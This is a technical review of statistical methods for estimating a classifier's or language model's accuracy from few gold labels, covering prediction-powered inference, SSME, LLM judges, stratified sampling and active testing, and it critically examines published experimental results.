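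A second simulation added gold labels for a random 50 of 500 items. The true share of positive items was 30% and the correlation was 0.5. J is again sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a negative J means the model is worse than chance. Each cell gives the root mean squared error of the estimated share, in percentage points, with the coverage of the 95% interval in brackets.

| Method | Good model (J = 0.75) | Weak model (J = 0.20) | Worse than chance (J = −0.30) |
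|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial with 50 labels | 3.7 (95%) | 6.4 (94%) | 5.9 (95%) |
| PPI | 4.8 (95%) | 8.9 (94%) | 10.8 (95%) |
| Labelled-only | 6.8 (92%) | 6.5 (93%) | 6.3 (94%) |
| Beta-binomial without labels | 8.3 (67%) | 31.8 (33%) | 37.5 (32%) |
| Majority vote of the ten answers | 6.7 (14%) | 21.5 (0%) | 32.1 (0%) |

Without labels, the beta-binomial model overstated the share of positives by 21 percentage points for the weak model and by 30 for the one that was worse than chance. In the second case, its estimate was approaching the mirror-image solution, in which 70% of items are positive. With labels, the beta-binomial model and PPI both had biases of at most one point. For the good model, using 50 labels in the beta-binomial model was about as accurate as using 150 labels alone, and using them in PPI was about as accurate as using 90 alone.

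That advantage arises partly because the simulated data came from the same model that the beta-binomial method fits. PPI keeps its coverage without assuming that model. It did worse than the labelled-only estimate for the two poor models because Zhang and Martinez used the original version, which always gives the proxy a weight of one.

### When each interval can be trusted

These conditions all assume that the evaluator chose the prompt, the judge and the method without using the labels in the test.

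| Method | Conditions for a trustworthy interval |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected average or majority vote | The two kinds of error happen to cancel, which only gold labels can confirm |
| Labelled-only, with a Wilson interval | A random labelled set of any size |
| Rogan–Gladen | The same s and t in the labelled set and the pool, a value of s + t − 1 well above zero, and enough right and wrong answers to estimate both rates. The interval may still be too wide to use |
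| PPI | A random labelled set, preferably with 30 labels or more, and at least a few disagreements between judge and gold labels |
| PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | As for PPI. With fewer than about 50 labels, the formula for PPI++ must also allow for the uncertainty in the weight |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | None established so far |
| Beta-binomial with gold labels | A random labelled set, and repeated answers that vary roughly as the model assumes |
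| Beta-binomial without gold labels | At least five answers per item, a correlation of about 0.25 or less, and a model known to be much better than chance |

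## Experiments that hide known labels and try to recover the accuracy

Simulated classifiers make only the mistakes that a researcher programs into them. To test the methods on real mistakes, researchers take a dataset in which every example has a gold label, hide most of the labels, and use each method to estimate the classifier's accuracy from the rest. They then use the hidden labels to measure how far off each estimate was.

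Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME and its rivals in this way. Each test had the same steps:

1. Set aside the examples used to train the classifiers, and split the rest at random into two halves.
2. From one half, draw 20, 50 or 100 examples with their gold labels and 1,000 more without.
3. Estimate every classifier's accuracy from these examples with each method.
4. Measure the true accuracy on the other half, which has between 2,550 and 70,439 examples, depending on the dataset.
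5. Record the size of the error in percentage points, averaged over the classifiers.
6. Repeat with 50 random splits and average the results.

The "true" accuracy has some sampling error too, but even with 2,550 examples it is only about 0.6 points.

### Classifiers built on language models

Two of the datasets were used to test classifiers built on language models. AG News contains news stories on four equally common subjects. One of its four classifiers was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, used zero-shot. It classified 85.6% of stories correctly. The other three were logistic regressions trained on 2,500 labelled stories, using embeddings from three OpenAI models. They classified 89% to 90% correctly.

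MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The four classifiers tested on it were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned in different ways. Three were right about 81% of the time, and the fourth was right 65% of the time.

Pseudo-labelling fits a logistic regression that predicts the gold label from all the classifiers' scores, and treats the regression's predictions for the pool as true labels. AutoEval, which Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AutoEval Done Right*, is a form of PPI++ that uses each classifier's own confidence as the proxy. The majority vote gave more weight to classifiers that did better on the labelled set. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

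| Dataset and gold labels | Labelled-only | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Pseudo-labelling | AutoEval | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 20 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| AG News, 50 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| AG News, 100 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| MultiNLI, 20 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| MultiNLI, 50 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
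| MultiNLI, 100 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

On MultiNLI, the labelled-only estimate would need about 280 labels to be as accurate as SSME was with 20, by the binomial formula. On AG News, it would need about 46 labels to match SSME with 20, but only about 55 to match SSME with 100. With 100 labels, ignoring the pool and counting right answers would therefore have given a better estimate than SSME.

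SSME loses its lead because its error hardly falls as labels are added. The labelled-only and AutoEval errors roughly halve between 20 and 100 labels, as expected of random error. The errors of SSME, majority vote and Dawid–Skene barely change, so they must be mostly bias. SSME's fit gives a labelled document the same weight as an unlabelled one, so 100 labelled documents have limited influence among 1,000 unlabelled ones.

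On MultiNLI, majority vote and Dawid–Skene gave worse estimates of accuracy than the labelled-only estimate at every label count. The likely cause is that the four classifiers share mistakes, since they are all versions of the same model. Dawid–Skene also did worse than majority vote, as it did in the earlier worked example where two classifiers shared mistakes.

Pseudo-labelling failed on AG News with 20 labels, because the regression had only 20 examples from which to learn how to use four classifiers' scores for four classes. With 100 labels, it matched the labelled-only estimate on AG News and beat it on MultiNLI. AutoEval stayed close to the labelled-only estimate throughout.

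### What the average improvement hides

Shanmugam and colleagues report that SSME reduced error by a factor of 2.3 and majority vote, the next best method, by a factor of 1.3. These figures are for 20 labels and combine accuracy with calibration error. The next table breaks them down, giving each method's error as a fraction of the labelled-only error, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Measure | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SSME |
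|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AG News | 0.94 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy, MultiNLI | 1.11 | 1.57 | 0.27 |
| Calibration error, AG News | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| Calibration error, MultiNLI | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.43 |

Majority vote's average of 0.79 gives the factor of 1.3, but most of the gain comes from estimating calibration error on MultiNLI. Without that row, its average would be 0.94. For accuracy alone, majority vote averages 1.02, slightly worse than the labelled-only estimate, while SSME averages 0.47, still an improvement by a factor of 2.1.

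The labelled-only estimate of calibration error is easy to improve on. With 20 labels, each bin contained so few that the estimate was off by 11.6 points on MultiNLI, even though the true calibration errors were only 6 to 9 points.

A method can also get the calibration error roughly right when its accuracy estimate is wrong, because calibration error ignores whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a classifier is right 81% of the time with an average confidence of 89%, so its calibration error is about 8 points. A method that estimates its accuracy at 93% would make it look underconfident by 4 points. The estimated calibration error would be off by only 4 points, even though the accuracy was off by 12. This could explain why Dawid–Skene was off by 11.7 points for accuracy on MultiNLI but by only 3.0 for calibration error.

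### Five tasks with two classes

The main tests of SSME used five binary classification tasks. Only one involved text, with seven versions of DistilBERT flagging toxic comments. Three used the records of emergency patients in Boston to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would soon return. The fifth was to predict whether a molecule stops a SARS coronavirus from maturing.

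The comparison also included two methods that evaluate one classifier at a time. Bayesian calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities to fit the gold labels, then uses the adjusted probabilities to estimate its accuracy. SPE (semi-supervised performance evaluation) fits a standard curve to the scores in each class. Shanmugam and colleagues also ran SSME on one classifier at a time to see how much it gains from having several. The table gives the error in estimated accuracy, in points, averaged over the five tasks.

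| Method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AutoEval | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| SPE | 12.9 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| Bayesian calibration | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| SSME, one classifier at a time | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| SSME | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

SSME had the lowest average error at every label count. With 20 labels, using all the classifiers together cut its error by about half. Bayesian calibration is the best alternative for someone with only one classifier.

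The hospital admission task shows most clearly how shared mistakes affect accuracy estimates. All nine classifiers were right about 74% of the time, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.93, so they were usually wrong about the same patients. With 20 labels, SSME was off by 1.9 points, majority vote by 16.3 and Dawid–Skene by 19.6, which presumably means that Dawid–Skene estimated the classifiers' accuracy at about 94%.

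SSME's advantage was largest for calibration error, which it estimated from 20 labels as precisely as 539 labels alone would allow. The next best method matched the precision of 110 labels. SSME was also useful for subgroups of patients, for which a small labelled set may contain no examples. For classifiers that predict death or intensive care, it reduced the estimation error within groups by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

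SSME estimated the area under the precision–recall curve poorly for the molecules. This measure summarises how precision falls as a classifier finds more of the positive cases. SSME was off by about 21 points at every label count, while the error from using only the labelled examples fell from 22 points with 20 labels to 12 with 100.

The paper reports an average improvement by a factor of 5.1 with 20 labels, over all five tasks and four measures, but two details of the calculation inflate this figure.

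Every labelled set had to contain at least one example of each class, which increased the error of the labelled-only estimate on the task where one class was rare. Fewer than 3% of patients returned to the emergency department, and the classifiers' accuracy of 97.7% suggests that they almost never predicted a return. A classifier that never predicts a return can score at most 95% on 20 patients if at least one of them returned. The labelled-only estimate was off by 5.1 points on this task, but its average error would have been about 2.9 points if the 20 patients had been drawn purely at random. SSME's improvement would then have been about sixfold instead of elevenfold. The rule makes almost no difference on AG News and MultiNLI, where the classes are equally common.

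The other is how the results are averaged. If a method cuts the error to a half on one task and to a tenth on another, the factors are 2 and 10, and their average is 6. The average remaining error is 30% of the original, which is a factor of only 3.3. The reported 5.1 for the two-class tasks matches an average of factors, but the 2.3 for the language-model datasets matches an average of remaining errors. Calculated from the remaining errors, the factor for the two-class tasks is 3.2. SSME therefore did somewhat worse on the language-model datasets, but the difference is smaller than the one between the published figures.

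### Stable estimates can still be wrong

The detailed results for toxic comments show whether SSME's estimates were too high or too low. Three versions of DistilBERT were trained in the ordinary way, three with IRM, and one with CORAL. IRM and CORAL are intended to make a model work equally well on different kinds of data. The table gives the average estimates with 20 labels.

| Training method | True accuracy | Dawid–Skene | SSME |
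|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three versions | 92.2% | 95.2% | 93.6% |
| IRM, three versions | 88.6% | 95.6% | 92.0% |
| CORAL, one version | 88.3% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

SSME and Dawid–Skene both overestimated the accuracy of the six classifiers that were closely related to others in the group and underestimated the accuracy of the one that wasn't. The IRM and CORAL classifiers were almost equally accurate, but SSME put the IRM classifiers 5.5 points ahead and Dawid–Skene put them 10.8 points ahead.

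SSME's estimates for a given classifier mostly stayed within about 2 points of their own average from one split to the next, while labelled-only estimates varied by about 14 points either way. This stability explains SSME's low average error. But an interval based only on how much the estimates vary would be too narrow, because it would ignore the bias. For the IRM versions, such an interval would usually have missed the true accuracy. SSME has no interval with guaranteed coverage, so it cannot replace a Wilson interval when a project has to prove that its classifier meets a standard.

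### How many classifiers, and which settings

SSME needs at least three classifiers to be worth using, judging by the toxic comments. Shanmugam and colleagues ran it there on every number of classifiers from two to seven:

| Number of classifiers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in accuracy, in points | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The labelled-only error on this task was 6.0 points with 20 labels, so two classifiers gave only a modest gain. Adding the third helped most. All seven classifiers were much better than chance, and the researchers warn that adding one worse than chance would probably do harm.

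The width of the bumps in SSME's density estimates matters even more. SSME sets it automatically with the Sheather–Jones procedure. Switching to Silverman's, another standard procedure, raised the error with 50 labels from 2.2 points to 6.5, which is worse than the labelled-only error of 4.0. With 100 labels, the error rose from 2.1 to 4.7, compared with 2.4 for labelled-only. Two fixed widths also did worse than the default. The paper describes the results as strong in all cases, but these figures suggest that SSME is rather fragile. Someone with only a few dozen labels would find it hard to notice that they had chosen a bad width.

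Another way to use several classifiers is to average their probabilities and treat the result as the probability of each label. This requires no fitting or gold labels. Shanmugam and colleagues compared it with SSME on census data, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained 500 sets of three simple classifiers, each on people from a different age range, and then made the probabilities more extreme, for example by turning 80% into 94%. SSME with 20 labels gave better estimates than averaging at every level of miscalibration, except for the area under the precision–recall curve, where the two were similar. The researchers did not try averaging on AG News or MultiNLI.

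### When there are more classes

The default version of SSME failed on ImagenetBG, an image dataset with nine classes. With four classifiers, its density estimates had to cover 32 dimensions, too many for 1,000 images. An alternative version uses a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation of the scores so that each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. The table shows the errors in the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

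| Gold labels | Labelled-only | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | AutoEval | SSME, default | SSME, normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The flow version was the most accurate here, but it was worse than the default on every two-class task. For predicting death or intensive care with 20 labels, its error was 9.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the default. On AG News the two were about equal, and on MultiNLI the default was better. The best version therefore seems to change somewhere between four and nine classes, but nobody has tested where.

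On this dataset, majority vote had less than half the labelled-only error at 20 labels. It also did about as well as SSME on the molecules. But it did poorly on MultiNLI and hospital admission, and a team can't tell without gold labels whether it will work well on their own data.

### How far the results apply to a new project

The language-model study has only one zero-shot classifier. The three embedding classifiers on AG News were trained on 2,500 labels, and a team with that many labels could use those labels to measure a classifier's accuracy to within about 1.2 points and would not need SSME. A team with a few dozen labels would more likely run several zero-shot models, or several prompts on one model, which these experiments did not test. Such classifiers might share more mistakes than a mixture of zero-shot and trained classifiers, and prompted models often give cruder probabilities.

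In all the experiments, the labelled and unlabelled examples also came from the same population. Shanmugam and colleagues leave cases where the populations differ for future work. If the labelled documents were from last year and the unlabelled ones from this year, SSME could learn the wrong link between scores and classes, and its estimates would probably look just as stable.

The results support using SSME for a second estimate when there are 20 to 50 labels, two to four classes and at least three different kinds of classifier. If the SSME estimate falls outside the Wilson interval for the estimate from the labelled examples alone, the evaluator should suspect SSME first, because the Wilson interval assumes only that the labelled examples were chosen at random.

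### A classifier's own confidence as the proxy

AutoEval looked much better when Boyeau and colleagues, who proposed it, tested it on images than it did in the tests on text. They estimated the accuracy of five ResNet image classifiers on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They revealed a small number of labels, treated the other images as the pool, and averaged the results over 250 random splits. The proxy for each image was the probability the classifier gave to its top answer.

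AutoEval increased the effective sample size by about 50%, so 100 labels gave about the same precision as 150 would have without it. Its intervals had the right coverage and were narrower than those computed from the labels alone. Plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) did almost as well, so the ResNets' confidence must have predicted well whether they were right. The version with a tuned weight was much better at ranking the five classifiers, because its intervals overlapped less often.

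On MultiNLI, AutoEval's errors were only 3% to 6% smaller than those from using the labelled examples alone, an improvement equivalent to having about 6% to 12% more labels. AutoEval showed no gain on AG News. Under the PPI++ formula, a gain equivalent to 50% more labels requires a correlation of about 0.58 between confidence and correctness, and the text classifiers probably fell well short of that.

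Even so, AutoEval is a safer choice than SSME when there are 100 labels or more. It needs no second model, it has little bias if the labelled examples are chosen at random, and its error keeps falling as labels are added. On AG News with 100 labels, its error was 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 for SSME.

### A stronger model as the judge

A judge that is much better than the classifier should save more labels than the classifier's own confidence. Dorner and colleagues measured how many labels a judge could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It resembles a classification task because each question has four possible answers. They took the published answers of well-known models and used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B to supply the labels in place of the answer key. They then computed the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, and used it to calculate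 the largest possible gain in effective sample size.

The gain was often far below a factor of two, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. The leading judges achieved a gain of more than two only when they judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the other models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, no pairing reached two, even when the best model judged the worst.

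The paper also reports results on MT-Bench, where human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4's choices nearly doubled the value of the expert labels for some chatbots, but did not fully double it for any.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped consistently. When Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate, the gain rose slightly above two. It stayed below two when the same judge assessed the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the provider reveals the probabilities, using them costs nothing, so a project should do so.

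The gain rarely exceeded two even within single subjects, where a judge may be stronger than it is overall. It exceeded two in 6 of the 57 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in only one when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge. When GPT-4 judged either of these two stronger models, the gain did not reach two in any subject.

These figures are upper limits, because they leave out the error added by estimating the judge's weight from a few labels. According to Dorner and colleagues, earlier studies that applied PPI to language models rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. The judges in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges would save more labels for small, cheap classifiers.

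Another experiment shows why it is risky to use a judge's labels without correction. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly. When its answers replaced the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models changed substantially. A simulated judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong one, preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Its errors were unrelated to the models' errors, so they lowered every model's score in much the same way. For ranking classifiers, a judge's accuracy can matter less than whether it makes the same mistakes as some of them.

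### Whether to drop the weaker judges

An evaluator with several judges must decide whether to use them all. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested whether to do so on four public benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is known. The groups of 38 to 174 judges consisted of prompted language models and reward models, which are trained to score answers. Li split the labels at random 100 times, each time making half available for weighting the judges and using the other half to measure the result.

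The table shows how often the combined verdict was right on two of the benchmarks, before any recalibration.

| How the votes were combined | JudgeBench, 38 judges | RewardBench, 104 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| All judges, weighted by accuracy | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Best five judges, weighted by accuracy | 79.3% | 95.9% |
| Best three judges, weighted by accuracy | 80.3% | 95.7% |

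Dropping the weaker judges helped. On JudgeBench, the best three were right 10 percentage points more often than the majority of all 38. Dawid–Skene hardly improved on the majority vote there, and its probabilities were badly overconfident. Li scored them with log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, where lower is better. Dawid–Skene's log loss was 1.68, much worse than the 0.69 from always giving each answer 50%.

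Li reaches the opposite conclusion, based on results after recalibration, and recommends keeping the weaker judges and using the labels for calibration. Recalibration fits a three-parameter curve that converts the combined score into a better probability. With it, the log loss on JudgeBench fell to 0.016 using all judges and 0.019 using the best five. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, it fell to 0.006 and 0.013. Using all judges also worked better than using the best five on the other two benchmarks, and with as few as 20 labels.

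These losses are too low to be believable. After recalibration, the accuracy of even the simple majority vote on JudgeBench rose from 70.4% to 100%. The curve's only input was the share of judges who voted for an answer, so it could change the confidence attached to a 60% majority but could not separate the correct 60% majorities from the wrong ones.

Most likely, the data coded the correct answer as "1" in nearly every pair. The curve then only had to learn to predict "1" every time, which takes a few dozen labels and no information from the judges. This would also explain why the log loss on JudgeBench fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. The paper's check, which replaced the true labels with random ones, found no problem, but it couldn't have detected this one because random labels are not all the same. A better check would swap the two answers in a random half of the pairs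 and recode the votes and labels to match.

The recalibrated results are therefore weak evidence for keeping every judge. The accuracies in the table are more trustworthy, because voting and weighting by accuracy treat the two answers alike. They support using only a few good judges. But even the smaller of these benchmarks provided 175 labels for choosing those judges. With 20 labels, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 9 points, so picking the best three of 38 would depend largely on luck.

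## Experiments on choosing which examples to label

Most of the estimates so far need a labelled set drawn at random from the pool. Most of those labels go to documents that the classifier gets right. If the classifier is 90% accurate, 100 labels will reveal only about ten mistakes. An evaluator might learn more by labelling documents the classifier is likely to get wrong, as long as the estimate corrects for the non-random selection.

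Labelling a random sample is still the safe default. It doesn't require knowing where the mistakes are, the Wilson interval applies directly, and the same labels can later test a different classifier or a different measure. Someone who labels only the hardest documents will underestimate the accuracy, and no formula can correct the estimate, because the easy documents had no chance of being selected. One of the sampling strategies in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) does this by taking the texts on which the language model's confidence is lowest.

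### Selection probabilities as weights

A chosen sample can give an unbiased estimate if every document has some chance of selection and the evaluator knows that chance. Let π be a document's selection probability. As before, Y is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if not. For a pool of N documents, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of accuracy is

(1/N) × sum of Y/π over the labelled documents.

A document with a 5% chance of selection appears in one sample in 20 and counts 20 times when it does, so on average it counts once. This holds for every document, so the estimate is right on average.

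Suppose a classifier is confident about 800 documents in a pool of 1,000 and unsure about the other 200. The evaluator labels 40 from each group and finds that the classifier is right on 38 from the confident group and 24 from the unsure group. The raw score is 62 out of 80, or 77.5%. But each document in the confident group had a 5% chance of selection and each one in the unsure group had a 20% chance, so the weights are 20 and 5. The weighted estimate is (38 × 20 + 24 × 5) / 1,000, or 88%.

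Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups and samples at random within each. How the labels are split between the groups affects the precision of the estimate. If the groups' true accuracies are 95% and 60%, the standard errors with 80 labels are as follows, ignoring a small correction for the finite pool.

| Design | Confident group | Unsure group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 64 | about 16 | 3.6 points |
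| In proportion to group size | 64 | 16 | 3.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 51 | 29 | 3.0 points |
| Equal numbers | 40 | 40 | 3.2 points |
| Mostly unsure documents | 10 | 70 | 5.6 points |

Neyman allocation gives the lowest possible error for a given set of groups. It labels each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's accuracy within the group. Here, 80 labels allocated this way give about the same error as 114 chosen at random. Shifting too many labels away from the documents the classifier is confident about gives a larger error than random sampling, because each of the ten confident documents labeled then represents 80 others. Proportional allocation reduces the error less, but it requires no guess about the accuracies and almost never does worse than a simple random sample.

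### Stratified sampling in practice

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, cheaper model, the surrogate, to form the groups. The surrogate answers every question ten times. The method puts questions on which all ten answers agree in one group and divides the rest into four by how much the answers vary. The surrogate's average consistency within a group then replaces the unknown p in Neyman's formula. The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is a poor guide, because sampling within each group is random.

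The experiments tested the method on four benchmarks with closed sets of answers, which makes the tasks similar to classification. The table gives the number of labels needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Random labels | Stratified labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
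| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The average saving is 23%, which is useful but modest. Better allocation would add little. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, proportional allocation cut the squared error by 9% on average, the surrogate's allocation by 16%, and the ideal allocation, which requires knowing all the answers, by 17%. To gain much more, an evaluator would need groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

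The design is also cautious, because Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. Apart from rounding, no group is therefore sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This caution probably explains why their result differs from the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, by Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025). Operational testing means testing software on the inputs it receives in real use. Asgari and colleagues compared seven sampling designs on a DistilBERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, with budgets of 50 to 800 labels. Simple random sampling was among the most accurate designs, and stratified sampling had the largest errors.

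The stratified design heavily favored doubtful reviews. With 200 labels, it found 70 to 79 of the classifier's mistakes, while random sampling found 16 to 23. The few labels left for the easy reviews presumably had to represent most of the pool, as in the last row of the table of standard errors. Each design ran only 30 times per setting, so small differences between the better designs may be noise.

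A team that wants to find mistakes to fix may still prefer such a design. Asgari and colleagues recommend DeepEST, an adaptive method that found 36 to 76 mistakes with 200 labels and had smaller estimation errors than stratified sampling. Another design, which samples with unequal probabilities, appears to find even more mistakes, but it can pick the same review repeatedly. On one dataset, its count was 350 mistakes from 800 labels, although the whole pool contained only about 141.

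### Active testing

In active testing, a surrogate model predicts the classifier's loss on each document, and the evaluator draws documents one at a time, giving those with higher predicted loss a higher probability of selection. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for large models. Their surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and is not updated afterwards.

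Their estimator, LURE, averages the losses on M labelled documents from a pool of N. The weight for the m-th draw is

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability of drawing that document at that step. If all the remaining documents are equally likely, the weight is 1. With 100 labels and a pool of 1,000, a first document drawn at twice the uniform rate has a weight of 0.55, and one drawn at a tenth of the uniform rate has a weight of 9.1. If the classifier unexpectedly fails on the second document, that single label adds 9.1 points to the estimated error rate.

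Berrada and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 to classify film reviews, financial news, hate speech and other texts. In the main comparison, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% for budgets of 1 to 400 labels. Random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to achieve the same reduction. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size.

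These figures may not apply to accuracy, because the experiments estimated log loss. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.6, while a right answer with the same confidence has a loss of 0.01. A few confident mistakes can therefore account for most of the average loss, which makes finding them more valuable than it is when estimating accuracy, where every mistake counts the same.

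Berrada and colleagues also report the median squared error across runs, which is barely affected by occasional runs that one huge weight has ruined. Liu and colleagues used the mean, which is sensitive to such runs. They tried two versions of LURE with 100 labels on their four benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights, because a document has a low selection probability, and therefore a large weight, when the surrogate is sure of an answer but the tested model fails.

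Wrong gold labels do the same kind of damage. In one of Berrada and colleagues' tests on film reviews, active testing did poorly with a 70-billion-parameter surrogate. They checked the 45 reviews with the largest losses and found that 75% had the wrong gold label. The surrogate and the tested model presumably agreed on the right answer for these reviews, so each had a low chance of selection, but any that were drawn counted as serious mistakes with large weights. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. An evaluator who pays for each label can't do this in advance, but can have a second person check any label that changes the estimate a lot.

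Bootstrapping the weighted losses roughly indicates the estimate's squared error. It was unreliable with fewer than about 100 labels, and most small projects have fewer than that.

### An experiment in which active testing failed

Shanmugam and colleagues compared SSME with other methods, including active testing. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task and method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
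|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, random labels | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| AG News, active testing | 8.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| MultiNLI, random labels | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| MultiNLI, active testing | 10.3 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Five two-class tasks, random labels | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Five two-class tasks, active testing | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Active testing did worse than random labelling on both language tasks. Increasing the number of labels from 20 to 100 didn't help, although the error of an unbiased estimate should roughly halve over that range.

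One possible cause is that the estimate leaves out the weights. Active testing favors examples the classifier is likely to get wrong, so an unweighted estimate would be too low. The detailed results for toxic comments don't show this bias. Averaged over the seven classifiers, active testing put the accuracy at 90.2%, and the true figure was 90.1%. Individual estimates varied by about 17 points either way, compared with 14 for random labels. Unstable weights would produce such scatter, but the error should still shrink, if slowly, as labels are added.

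A poor surrogate seems more likely to explain why the error stayed flat. The paper's main text cites the original form of active testing, but its appendix cites a variant called active surrogate estimation. This variant uses the gold labels only to improve the surrogate, then calculates accuracy from the surrogate's guesses for the whole pool. If the surrogate learns little from the labels, more labels make little difference to the estimate. Berrada and colleagues point out that with a fixed surrogate the estimate never changes, and in their tests the variant did much worse than LURE in most cases.

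The result is therefore stronger evidence against one implementation than against active testing in general. It is still a warning for small projects, because an evaluator who runs the method once would see a plausible accuracy estimate and no sign that it was 10 points off.

### Active statistical inference

Active statistical inference combines chosen labels with a proxy. It starts from the proxy's verdict F on every document and corrects it wherever there is a gold label:

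(1/N) × [sum of F over the pool + sum of (Y − F)/π over the labelled documents].

If every document has the same selection probability, this is essentially PPI. The best probabilities are proportional to the proxy's typical error on each document, √(average of (Y − F)²), so documents on which the proxy is unreliable should be more likely to be selected, even if the classifier does well on them.

Suppose a judge is confident about 800 documents and unsure about 200, and is wrong on 2% of the first group and 25% of the second. With 80 labels, the best rule selects about 5% of the confident group and 19% of the unsure group. The table compares this rule with random selection and with an even mixture of the two. It also shows what happens if the judge is overconfident and wrong on 15% of the confident group.

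| Selection rule | Standard error, judge as expected | Standard error, overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| By the judge's uncertainty | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Half and half | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |

When the measure of uncertainty is accurate, 80 chosen labels give about as good an estimate as 116 random ones, but when it is misleading, they give a worse estimate than 80 random ones. The mixture loses little in either case, because no document's probability of being chosen falls below half the random rate and no weight can more than double.

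Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give a method for choosing this mixture. They estimate the proxy's error on each document and pick the mixture with the smallest predicted variance, allowing for mistakes in the error estimates. In large samples, a well-estimated mixture does no worse than selecting purely at random or purely by uncertainty. They tested the method on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, using a proxy deliberately trained on too little data. Selection by uncertainty had a smaller effective sample size than random selection, and the mixture had the largest. All three kept the intended coverage of 90%, so the poor uncertainty scores reduced precision but didn't make the intervals invalid.

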